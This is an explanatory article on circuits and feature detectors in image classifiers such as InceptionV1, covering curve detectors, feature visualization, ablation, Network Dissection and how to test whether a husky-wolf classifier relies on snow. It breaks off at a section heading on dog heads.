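# Circuits in image classifiers: feature detectors, how they combine, and how to find a shortcut such as snow in a husky–wolf classifier

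## How an image classifier computes, and what its test accuracy leaves open

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers in use are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure sets the constants in that arithmetic using labelled examples, and no programmer writes down what distinguishes one class from another. A network that separates wolves from huskies well on its test photographs may be relying on the muzzle and ears, or on the snow behind most of the wolves, and nobody can tell which from its test accuracy. One way to find out is to trace the network's arithmetic. Researchers do this by studying feature detectors, which are parts of the network that become active when a nameable pattern such as a curve is present, and circuits, which are sets of features or components together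 with the weighted connections between them.

### From pixels to a class score

A photograph enters the network as a block of numbers. InceptionV1 takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 numbers in all. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced this network, also known as GoogLeNet, in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014).

The basic unit of calculation is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the total by zero if it is negative. That last step has the name ReLU, for rectified linear unit. In symbols, a neuron with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and constant $b$ has the activation

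$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

An input with a positive weight excites the neuron, and an input with a negative weight inhibits it. For example, a neuron might have weight +1 on three pixels in a column, −1 on the three pixels to their right, and no constant. Where the left column is bright (0.9 each) and the right column is dark (0.1 each), its activation is 2.7 − 0.3 = 2.4. On an evenly bright patch of sky, the sum is zero. On an edge with dark and light swapped, the sum is −2.4, which ReLU turns into zero. With just six weights, the neuron is a crude detector of one kind of edge. Without ReLU, a stack of weighted sums would reduce to a single weighted sum, so extra layers would add nothing.

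An edge can appear anywhere in an image, so learning a separate edge neuron for each position would be wasteful. A convolution instead applies the same small pattern of weights at every position, and the resulting grid of activations is called a channel. The first layer of InceptionV1 has 64 such patterns, each covering 7 by 7 pixels and moving two pixels at a time, which gives 64 channels of 112 by 112 activations. The next layer takes these channels as its input. A channel in one layer may connect to a channel in the next through, say, a 5 by 5 grid of weights, where each weight sets how much activity at that relative position raises or lowers the later activation. Because all positions in a channel share their weights, researchers usually refer to the whole channel as one neuron.

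InceptionV1 has 22 layers with weights. From input to output, the grids shrink from 112 by 112 to 7 by 7 while the number of channels grows from 64 to 1,024, so the late layers hold many kinds of information about large regions of the picture and little about exact positions. Most of the network consists of nine modules, each running convolutions of several sizes side by side and stacking their outputs. The circuits literature labels these modules mixed3a to mixed5b, in order from input to output.

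At the top the network averages each of the 1,024 last channels over its grid. Its final layer then computes one number for each class, the logit, as a weighted sum of those averages:

$$z_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\,a_k + b_c.$$

Here $a_k$ is the average activation of channel $k$ and $w_{ck}$ is the weight from that channel to class $c$. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. It has the convenient property that the odds between two classes depend only on the difference between their logits:

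$$\log\frac{p_{\text{wolf}}}{p_{\text{husky}}} = z_{\text{wolf}} - z_{\text{husky}} = \sum_k (w_{\text{wolf},k} - w_{\text{husky},k})\,a_k + (b_{\text{wolf}} - b_{\text{husky}}).$$

For example, if a channel has activation 2.0 and weights of 0.5 to wolf and −0.1 to husky, it adds 1.2 to the wolf score's lead over the husky score, which multiplies the odds of wolf against husky by about 3.3. The calculation is the same whether the channel responds to muzzles or to snow.

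The network's weights start out arbitrary, and training adjusts them by gradient descent. The procedure runs labelled photographs through the network, measures how far the output probabilities are from the correct labels, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error, and moves every weight a small step in that direction. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Only the labels indicate what matters in a picture, so the network can learn to use any pattern in the pixels that helps predict them.

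### ImageNet, InceptionV1 and the vision transformer

InceptionV1's training photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures from the web. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the part that became the standard contest for image classifiers. It has 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test. Of the 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds. The organisers replaced 90 older categories with dog breeds in 2012 to test fine distinctions, such as that between Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, which are separate classes. A network trained on these classes is likely to develop many feature detectors for fur, snouts and ears.

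InceptionV1 won the 2014 contest with a top-5 error of 6.67%, meaning that the right label was missing from its five best guesses on about one photograph in fifteen. That figure comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each picture. Researchers study a single network, which had an error of 10.07% with one crop per picture. Later networks are more accurate, but InceptionV1 remains important because it was the first in which researchers studied circuits in detail. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) takes its main examples from InceptionV1 and reports thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons.

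Many later image models use a different design, the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues presented in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts the picture into square patches, for example 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels for a picture of 224 by 224. It turns each patch into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and adds information about the patch's position. One extra vector, the class token, starts with no picture content, and the model uses its final value to classify the picture. The layers alternate between two kinds of block. Attention heads move information between patches. Each head computes how strongly one position should draw on every other and copies over a weighted mixture. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks are small networks of neurons that work on each position separately. Both kinds of block add their results to the vectors rather than overwriting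 them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), a paper on language models. The final class vector is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the heads and MLP blocks have added at that position, so it is possible to calculate how much each one contributed. The best of the 2020 models, after training on about 300 million additional images, named the right ImageNet class with its first guess 88.55% of the time, close to the accuracy of a single InceptionV1 with five guesses.

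*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. The networks were trained on 400 million captioned pictures to produce similar vectors for a picture and its description. CLIP can therefore classify a photograph by comparing its vector with those of phrases such as "an image of a husky".

### Ablation

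Thousands of channels or dozens of heads can contribute to a classifier's answer. Ablation tests the effect of one such component by removing its signal, leaving the rest of the network as it is, and measuring how the output changes. Later layers still need a number in that place, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average over a collection of images, which removes the variation between images and keeps the constant part.

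The choice of replacement value can change the result. If a component's activation always lies between 4 and 6, the later layers never received a zero from it in training, so zeroing it may do damage more because the input is unusual than because information is lost. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, also argues that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state. But in the convolutional networks of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), which classified small pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset, zeroing channels did significantly less damage than setting them to their means, perhaps because a channel that follows a ReLU is at zero over much of a picture anyway. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), propose another replacement, the constant that harms the network's performance least. A reported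 effect of ablation is hard to interpret without knowing which replacement the experimenter used.

The result also depends on which path the experimenter cuts. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) studied three CLIP models with vision transformers. They replaced everything that the MLP blocks add directly to the final class vector with its average over ImageNet's validation photographs. Accuracy in the middle-sized model fell from 75.25% to 74.12%, and the largest drop among the three was about three percentage points. Doing the same to the last four attention layers severely reduced performance. The experiment removed only the MLP blocks' direct contribution. Later attention heads still received the blocks' output through the residual stream, so the small drop doesn't show that the network could do without them.

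### Why held-out accuracy cannot settle what a network learned

Classifiers are usually tested by splitting the labelled photographs at random, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the other. A network that had only memorised its training pictures would do badly on the held-out ones, but a network that relied on a coincidental pattern present in both parts could still do well.

ImageNet shows how training and test photographs can share the same coincidences. Its makers typed class names, synonyms and translations into image search engines, and paid workers then confirmed that each picture contained the named object. Russakovsky and colleagues gathered the validation and test photographs by the same strategy and divided them at random. A manual check of 1,500 test images found only five labelling errors, but a correct label only means that the wolf is in the picture. If photographs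 of wolves on the web tend to have snow in them, the test photographs will too.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons, as a minimal example of the problem. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where location no longer predicted the shape, because it had learned to use location.

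A larger test of the same kind would not have exposed this. Call the shape rule $f$ and the location rule $g$. If $f(x) = g(x)$ for every picture $x$ that the source can produce, the two rules get the same score on any number of test pictures. More pictures make the estimate of that score more precise, but they can't show which rule the classifier uses. Real coincidences are less exact, but a rule that relies on one can still score well. If there is snow behind 95% of the wolves and 5% of the huskies, a rule based only on snow is right 95% of the time.

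Test pictures from a different source, or with the suspected cue changed, do distinguish between the rules, and Geirhos and colleagues want such tests to become standard practice. But somebody has to suspect the cue first. Moving the shapes around exposes the location rule, while exposing the pixel-counting rule requires randomising the shapes' sizes. A network using either rule would do well on a test set that varies neither location nor size. This is a major reason to look inside the network, where researchers might find a component that responds to a cue nobody had thought of.

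### Present, represented, used

Whether a classifier uses snow to identify wolves involves three questions, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others. First, do snow and the wolf label tend to occur together in the images? Second, does the network represent snow, meaning that the activation of some neuron or weighted combination of neurons follows the amount of snow? Third, does the output depend on that signal, so that the wolf logit would change if the snow signal changed and everything else stayed fixed? Researchers call this dependence reliance.

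A cue can be present in the images without affecting the network's answer. The network that used the location of the stars and moons was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, because of its design, could not have taken this shortcut with the same images.

A network can also represent a cue without using it for a given decision. A classifier with 1,000 classes can use a snow channel for classes other than wolf, such as ski slopes and snowploughs. If that channel is in the last layer and has equal weights to wolf and husky, then $w_{\text{wolf},k} - w_{\text{husky},k}$ is zero and the channel doesn't affect the comparison between them, however active it is. A channel in an earlier layer is harder to rule out because it may act through other channels. But if the output changes when only the snow changes, the network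 must carry information about snow, though that information may be spread over many neurons in a form no person would recognise.

Each question needs different evidence. We can answer the question about the images by counting photographs, without using the network. Recording activations on pictures with and without snow gives evidence about whether the network represents snow. Testing whether the wolf logit depends on snow requires an intervention on the picture or the network. A correlation between a snow channel and the wolf logit doesn't establish dependence, because if most wolves in the photographs stand in snow, the two will rise together even in a classifier that relies only on the muzzle.

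Gandelsman and colleagues tried this kind of intervention on CLIP. They used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water or land, some of them mismatched. They had already matched each attention head's output to a set of text descriptions, and found that some heads mainly represented places and scenery. Removing the heads associated with the background raised CLIP's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 48% to 73%. So the network represented the background, and its answers depended on it. The removed heads may also have carried other information, and since CLIP still misclassified more than a quarter of the worst group, some of the background signal may well have reached the output by other routes.

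## What makes a neuron a feature detector

Calling a channel a snow channel, or an attention head a background head, makes a claim about what activates it. The claim can be false even if every photograph that strongly activates the channel contains snow, because those photographs have other things in common. Researchers have tested such a claim most thoroughly on a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves. That work took months for ten neurons, so it also matters how reliable the quicker tests are.

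### Features as directions

At any one position in the picture, a layer with $n$ channels has $n$ activations. A direction in that layer is a list of $n$ weights, and the activation along it is the weighted sum

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,a_i(x).$$

Olah and colleagues define a feature as a single number that depends on the input, and propose that a network's features correspond to directions. The simplest direction is a single neuron, with weight 1 on itself and 0 on all the others. If three neurons have activations 2, 5 and 1, the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) has the value 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. Apart from a constant, the wolf score minus the husky score is also a direction in the last layer, with weights $w_{\text{wolf},k} - w_{\text{husky},k}$.

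Any list of weights gives a direction, so a given direction may not have a description in words. A direction is a feature detector only if it tracks a property we can name, such as a curve or a floppy ear, even if it does so noisily.

The stars-and-moons problem also occurs inside the network, where it is hard to tell a detector of one thing from a detector of something that usually accompanies it. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur texture and a dog's body. The activations of detectors for the two would rise and fall together on ordinary photographs of dogs. Only one of the detectors would respond to a fur rug or a hairless dog, but few photographs show either.

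The statement "this neuron detects curves" combines three claims. The first is that curves themselves activate the neuron, rather than something that usually appears with them. The second is that it responds to curves of many sizes and colours, and the third is that nothing unrelated activates it. Evidence for one of these claims may do little to support the others.

### Dataset examples and feature visualization

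The easiest evidence to collect is dataset examples. The researcher runs many photographs through the network, records the neuron's activation on each, and looks at the ones with the highest values. These photographs contain what activates the neuron in practice, along with whatever else tends to appear with it.

Feature visualization produces a new picture instead. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, describe the usual procedure, which starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels so as to raise the neuron's activation. Training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. As an optimisation problem, the aim is to find

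$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\big[\,a_k(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big],$$

where $a_k(x)$ is the activation of neuron $k$ (for a channel, usually the average over its grid), $R(x)$ is a penalty on noisy or unnatural pictures, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each step moves the pixels a little way along the gradient of the expression in brackets.

Without such a penalty, the result tends to be unreadable noise. Researchers also shift and rotate the picture slightly between steps. They often produce several pictures at once, with a reward for variety, in case the neuron responds to more than one thing. Zimmermann and colleagues caution that these additions may affect how faithfully the picture shows what activates the neuron. For example, a picture might have a smooth area because the neuron responds to smoothness or because the penalty discourages noise.

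### The curve detectors of mixed3b

Layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 contains ten neurons that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each neuron responding to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons are curve detectors. The same arguments can serve as a checklist for other neurons, since none is specific to curves.

Feature visualization reliably produces curves for these neurons, even with a reward for variety. This counts against the idea that the neurons respond to something that often appears with curves. For neuron 379, the optimisation produced curves, though it could have produced clock hands and numerals if they had raised the activation. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate this neuron show clocks, so someone who had only the photographs might take it for a clock detector. However, feature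 visualization only finds what activates a neuron most strongly. A neuron might reach its maximum activation for perfect curves and a third of that level for something quite different.

Dataset examples can address that possibility if the researcher looks beyond the top few. Neuron 379 is active in about 11% of cases, and strong activations are exponentially rarer than weak ones. Without seeing the activations, a member of the team sorted more than 800 image crops by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves of an opposing orientation, and unrelated images. The strongest activations came from clear curves. Weaker ones came from curves that were too flat, interrupted or slightly off the preferred orientation. The most strongly inhibited cases were curves more than 45 degrees from that orientation.

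The weak activations are less clear-cut. They are so common that clear curves make up only a small share of the cases in which the neuron is active. When cases are weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the total. The team attributes much of the remainder to labelling errors. A neuron's value before the ReLU is a weighted sum, so one can calculate what each earlier neuron contributed, and these contributions revealed faint curves in many crops that the labeller had called unrelated. This explanation is reasonable, but it uses the neuron's own inputs to correct the labels that were meant to check it.

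Synthetic images avoid the problem because the experimenter knows exactly what is in them. The team drew curves and varied their orientation, curvature, colour and background. Simple drawings without clocks or wheels raised the neuron's activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and colour and brightness made little difference. Straight lines and sharp corners had much weaker effects. A corner did activate the neuron somewhat when one of its sides ran along the tangent of the preferred curve, as expected if the neuron assembles a curve from short pieces. One weakness was that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could change the activation by several standard deviations.

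The joint tuning argument concerns the ten neurons as a family. When the team rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron's activation faded and the activation of the neuron for the next orientation rose, and so on around the circle. Ten unrelated neurons that only looked alike in their visualizations would be unlikely to do this. The coverage of orientations is not quite even, and neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations help fill some of the gaps.

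The three remaining arguments come from the network's connections. The weights leading into a curve detector come mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers, and their arrangement can be read as a procedure for finding curves. A second major cause of the neuron's firing is unlikely because it would need strong weights of its own, although Olah and colleagues do not understand many of the small weights. Later neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, which is consistent with the network using the signal to represent curves. The team also set all the weights of a small circuit by hand, using only their account of how curve detection works, and the result behaved much like the original, which probably would not have happened if the account were merely plausible.

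These seven arguments are strong together because they have different weaknesses. Photographs don't separate what activates a neuron from what tends to appear alongside it. Drawings do, but they cover only the shapes someone thought to draw, whereas examining the weights covers every input in principle. As Olah and colleagues acknowledge, all seven can still miss a rare second cause, some other kind of picture that activates the neuron only occasionally or weakly. If one in 10,000 photographs were of this kind, a check of 800 random photographs would miss it about 92% of the time. A picture that is rare in ImageNet may also be common where the network is later used.

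Short lines at right angles to the curve also slightly raise a curve detector's activation, and this effect is unexplained. The lines appear in the visualizations as a comb-like fringe. The neuron might respond to them because wheels have spokes and clock faces have marks, or because the response helps later neurons detect fur. The response might also be a by-product of an easy way to build a curve detector.

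### A feature that nobody had predicted

High-low frequency detectors are neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 that activate when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail and the other side is smooth or blurred. Like the curve detectors, they form a family that covers different orientations. They are a better test of whether careful study can reveal something unexpected, because curves are an obvious thing for an image classifier to detect, and researchers could have found curve detectors because they were looking for them.

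These neurons at first confused Olah and colleagues, but in hindsight their use seems simple. In a photograph of an animal with sharp fur against a blurred background, the change in the amount of detail marks the animal's outline. Later neurons combine this signal with others, such as changes in colour, to detect the boundaries of objects. Similar neurons appear in three other convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, though Olah and colleagues call their evidence for this anecdotal.

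All seven arguments can be adapted to high-low frequency detectors, but they take more work for complicated features. For example, making synthetic images for a neuron that seems to respond to dog heads from any angle requires a three-dimensional model of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues consider feature visualization and dataset examples together to be strong evidence already, and for most neurons no one has looked at any other evidence.

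### Scoring every neuron against a list of concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced *Network Dissection*, which replaces the researcher's judgement with a score for how well each neuron outlines each of 1,197 concepts. The method uses a collection of images in which people have marked objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel, and have labelled textures and scenes for whole images. A program labelled colours by giving each pixel one of eleven common colour names.

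For neuron $k$, the method first finds the threshold $T_k$ that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. It enlarges the neuron's grid of activations to the size of the picture and keeps the region at or above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region with the label for concept $c$, the score is the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, with both sums running over the whole collection:

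$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose a neuron's active regions cover 1,000 pixels in all, snow covers 3,000, and 400 pixels belong to both. The union is 3,600 pixels, so the score is 400/3,600, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector if its best score is above 0.04, and they name it after the best-scoring concept.

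That cut-off is easier to pass for some concepts than for others. If the active region and the marked region are the same size, an overlap of just under 8% of each is enough. But if a concept covers 10% of all the pixels counted and the active region covers 0.5%, a neuron scores only 0.05 even when its active region lies entirely within the concept. Bau and colleagues, who wanted to compare networks, report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. Passing the cut-off is weak evidence that a particular neuron detects a concept.

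In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, human raters accepted 71% of the method's labels as descriptions of what the neuron responded to, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only the neurons whose meaning people had already agreed on, which were 194 of the 256 in the last convolutional layer.

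The method can't return a concept missing from its list, so it would have had no name for high-low frequency detectors. It also has trouble separating a concept from things that appear with it. A person described one neuron as "horizontal lines", while the method labeled it "crosswalk". In mixed3b of InceptionV1, the best-matching label for neuron 372 is "cat", but the neuron seems to respond to whiskers that point left. High overlap with a concept shows that the neuron is active where the concept appears, but other things may be there too.

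Bau and colleagues also used the score to test whether single neurons match concepts more often than random mixtures of neurons do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each channel with a mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it exactly and leave the network's answers unchanged. After the rotation, the number of distinct concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%. Individual neurons are therefore much better places to look for features than random mixtures, though other mixtures may be better still.

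### Can people predict what a neuron will do?

If a picture explains a neuron, someone who has seen it should be able to predict the neuron's activation on new photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on InceptionV1. Participants saw pictures that activate a channel very strongly and others that activate it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would strongly activate it, so guessing would be right half the time.

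Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic visualizations. With photographs, included as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered nearly four seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 participants were right 72% of the time with visualizations and 91% with photographs. People with experience of neural networks did no better than people without it. Participants did only slightly better on channels that looked especially readable than on random ones, which is evidence against the idea that published visualizations work only because researchers picked the best ones.

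One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage in predicting the response to other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the whole purpose is to explain how the network handles photographs. A more important limitation here is that the test can fail to distinguish the feature that causes a channel to respond from features that often appear with it. A participant who thinks a channel responds to dogs and one who thinks it responds to fur will usually choose the same photograph, and both will be right. The extra help from photographs may come partly from these accompanying features, which appear in both the examples and the new photographs.

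The 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues comes closer to testing causes. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two versions, each with a square patch covering a different place. Participants had to say which version activated the channel more. Someone who knows, for example, that the channel responds to a dog's eye and not the whole head should do well. Participants were right about 67% of the time with synthetic visualizations, 66 to 67% with photographs or other kinds of example, and 60% with no examples. The experiment found no advantage for synthetic visualizations over photographs, although advocates of feature visualization had argued that it isolates causes in a way photographs cannot. This doesn't contradict the curve research, because the result concerns what people learn from looking at the pictures, and the curve research also used drawings and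 weights.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units (neurons or channels) from nine networks, including vision transformers and models trained on 400 million captioned pictures. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the InceptionV1 network of 2014. With photographs as examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks.

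Even that figure depends on choosing extreme cases. For two of the networks, the experimenters repeated the test with new photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top, while keeping the example pictures the same. Accuracy fell steeply when the examples were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic visualizations. The milder photographs may activate the unit for a different reason, which the examples never showed. The experimenters reply that the activations form one smooth distribution with no separate group at the top, but weak responses to a second cause could lie within that distribution. Either way, the top examples are a poor guide to what the unit responds to at lower activations.

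In 2024, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, replaced the participants with a program. The program made the same choice by comparing each new photograph with the examples, using a measure of visual similarity fitted to human judgements. Its scores correlated with the human results at 0.80 across individual units, and noise in the human data would limit any method to about 0.82. The program also picked out previously untested units that people later found especially easy or hard.

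This made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, of which GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. In a ResNet-50 trained for the study, the average score peaked at about 0.93 after one pass through the training photographs, then declined while accuracy rose. The experimenters suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as one for the colour blue, which makes a fish slightly more likely, and later replaces them with more complicated ones. A high score means that the pictures that activate a unit look alike to people, not that people would name the unit correctly.

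### Do visualizations and photographs take the same path?

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) raises a more basic objection. Suppose a neuron near the output responds to cats. Photographs of different cats should activate many of the same neurons in earlier layers, such as those for paws and whiskers. If the cat neuron's visualization explains how the network handles cats, it should activate those earlier neurons too.

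One study compared a network's activations for feature visualizations and natural images, layer by layer. It used the similarity between two photographs of the same class as the upper limit and the similarity between photographs of different classes as the baseline. The study found that networks process visualizations largely along different paths from natural images. Someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations show something unrelated while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

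This weakens the claim that a visualization establishes a cause. The picture does cause the activation, but perhaps through computations that photographs seldom trigger. Geirhos and colleagues still consider visualizations useful for studying what a network represents, and they offer their comparison as a way to check reliability. The case for the curve detectors still holds because photographs and plain drawings support the same conclusion as the visualizations. The case is weaker for a neuron when the main evidence is a visualization.

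### Snow, or something pale and smooth?

In a classifier that separates wolves from huskies, the hundred photographs that most strongly activate a late-layer channel might all have snow on the ground. The channel could be a snow detector, or it could respond to any pale, smooth area low in the picture. The photographs alone don't show which.

More of the top-ranked photographs won't help, since fresh snow in the foreground fits both "snow" and "pale, smooth and low". A visualization may not help much either. If it comes out pale and smooth, the smoothness may come from the penalty on noise. The image also gives little information about position, because the optimisation usually averages over the channel's whole grid. Network Dissection would probably report "snow" in both cases if its list of concepts includes snow, because the list has no entry for "pale, smooth and low".

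The useful pictures are those on which the two descriptions disagree.

| Test picture | If it detects snow | If it detects pale, smooth, low areas |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh snow across the foreground | active | active |
| White sand or a pale carpet across the foreground | inactive | active |
| Snow on branches in the upper half, dark ground below | active | inactive |
| Trampled snow in deep shade | active | inactive |
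| The first picture with the snow recoloured dark brown | probably inactive | inactive |

A collection of photographs may contain a few examples of the middle three rows, which are worth looking for among the moderate activations as well as the highest. Edited or rendered pictures allow finer control, because a researcher can vary brightness, texture and height independently to test all eight combinations. The researcher can then slide a patch of snow from the bottom of the picture to the top while recording the activation, much as the curve researchers rotated their photographs.

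The network's design also affects whether a channel can respond to height in the picture. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so a channel in an early layer can hardly detect that something is low in the picture. In a late layer, each activation depends on a large part of the picture, so a channel could detect height indirectly by responding to a pale area with trees or an animal above it. A vision transformer receives the position of each patch as an input and could learn to use height directly. Strong connections from detectors of snow's grain and sparkle would suggest that the channel detects snow, while connections mainly from brightness detectors, with inhibition from edge and texture detectors, would suggest that it detects pale areas.

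The channel may well fit neither description. If nearly every pale foreground in the training photographs was snow, training did little to make the network separate the two, and the channel's response to white sand could be largely an accident. Reporting the measurements would then be more accurate than choosing a name. A name can also lead to mistakes in later experiments. Someone who thinks the channel detects only snow might replace the snow behind a wolf with white sand and find that the wolf score stays the same. They may conclude that the classifier ignores the background, when the sand has activated the same channel.

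## How circuits combine feature detectors into a classifier

In InceptionV1, a neuron that detects dog heads takes input from detectors of eyes, snouts and fur, which take input from detectors of curves and edges. Someone who knows what the earlier neurons detect can often work out from the weights how the later neuron combines them. Olah and colleagues call such a group of connected features a circuit. Its nodes are features, each a neuron or a direction, and its edges are the weights between features in adjacent layers. They often study circuits with fewer than a dozen features, though a circuit can be much larger.

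### Reading the weights

In a fully connected layer, the edge between two neurons is a single number. In a convolutional layer it is the small grid of weights described earlier. The value of neuron $j$ at position $p$, before the ReLU, is

$$z_j(p) = b_j + \sum_i \sum_d W_{ji}(d)\,a_i(p+d),$$

where $a_i(p+d)$ is the activation of earlier neuron $i$ at an offset $d$ from that position. The edge from $i$ to $j$ is the whole grid $W_{ji}$. A positive number means that activity of the earlier neuron at that offset counts as evidence for the later feature, and a negative number means that it counts as evidence against. If the grid from a wheel detector has positive weights in its bottom row and zeros elsewhere, then only wheels in the lower part of the later neuron's window raise its activation.

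These numbers can't be interpreted without knowing what neuron $i$ detects. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah gives this as the reason researchers often inspect a network's first-layer weights but not those of later layers. The inputs to the first layer are colours, which need no interpretation.

A connection's weight is the same for every picture. Its contribution measures its effect on a particular picture and equals the weight multiplied by the earlier neuron's activation, so even a connection with a large weight contributes nothing if the earlier neuron is inactive. Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) used contributions in *Curve Detectors* to find the faint curves that the labeller had missed.

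Published weight grids for InceptionV1 are often approximations. Many of its neurons, including the curve detectors, receive their input through a 1 by 1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, followed by a 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 convolution. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together and treat the product as one grid, which ignores a ReLU between the convolutions. They also leave out many small weights.

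### From edges to curves and circles

InceptionV1's first layer consists mostly of detectors for edges and colour contrasts. Detectors for lines and small curves appear by the third convolutional layer. Curve detectors occur in four consecutive layers, and the ten mixed3b neurons described earlier are in the third.

The grid of weights connecting a simpler curve detector in mixed3a to a mixed3b neuron of similar orientation has strong positive weights in the shape of the curve, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. The mixed3b neuron therefore activates more when the earlier detector responds, at any point along the arc, to a short curve tangent to the arc there. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the arc.

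The negative weights probably fix a fault in the early detectors. *Curve Detectors* reports that the mixed3a neurons also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, and that the mixed3b neurons don't. Suppose an early arch detector has activation 1 for an arch and 0.3 for a bowl (an upside-down arch), and an early bowl detector has activation 0.3 for an arch and 1 for a bowl. Ignoring position, suppose the later arch detector has weight +1 from the early arch detector and −1 from the early bowl detector. An arch gives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A bowl gives 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, which the ReLU turns into zero. Without the negative weight, a bowl would give 0.3, and the later detector would have the same fault as the early one.

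The weights also rotate with the orientation of the curve. Take two later detectors, $j$ and $j'$, whose preferred curves differ by a rotation $R$, and let $i$ and $i'$ be early detectors that differ by the same rotation. Then, roughly,

$$W_{j'i'}(Rd) \approx W_{ji}(d).$$

Olah and colleagues call a circuit with this kind of symmetry equivariant. Equivariance saves work, because an explanation of one curve detector also explains the rest of the family. It is also evidence that the interpretation is correct. Convolution applies the same weights at every position in the image, but nothing in the network's design requires the weights to follow the same pattern for every orientation. Training still produced much the same pattern across orientations, which would be unlikely if the pattern were only noise.

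In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built curve detectors by hand from this account. A small Python program set the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, going from edges to lines and small curves and then to full curves. On drawn curves of various radii and orientations, the activations of the hand-built neurons approximated those of InceptionV1's curve detectors. The hand-built version was less tolerant of changes in colour and texture, so the account leaves out some of what makes the original work on photographs. The match shows that the described procedure is sufficient to detect curves, but a different procedure could give similar outputs, so the evidence that InceptionV1 uses this one still comes from its own weights.

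Curves combine into circles in the same way. A small-circle detector in mixed3a takes input from small curve detectors and from a cruder circle detector in the layer before. For a circle, the arch has to be above the centre and the bowl below it. If the two swap places, the curves bend away from the centre, and mixed3b has neurons that respond to that pattern. The two kinds of neuron can use the same inputs and differ only in the positions of the weights in their grids.

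Features in later layers are harder to name. One neuron in mixed4a appears to detect upward-facing curves, but it also has unexplained responses at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues think it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

### Dog heads facing left and right

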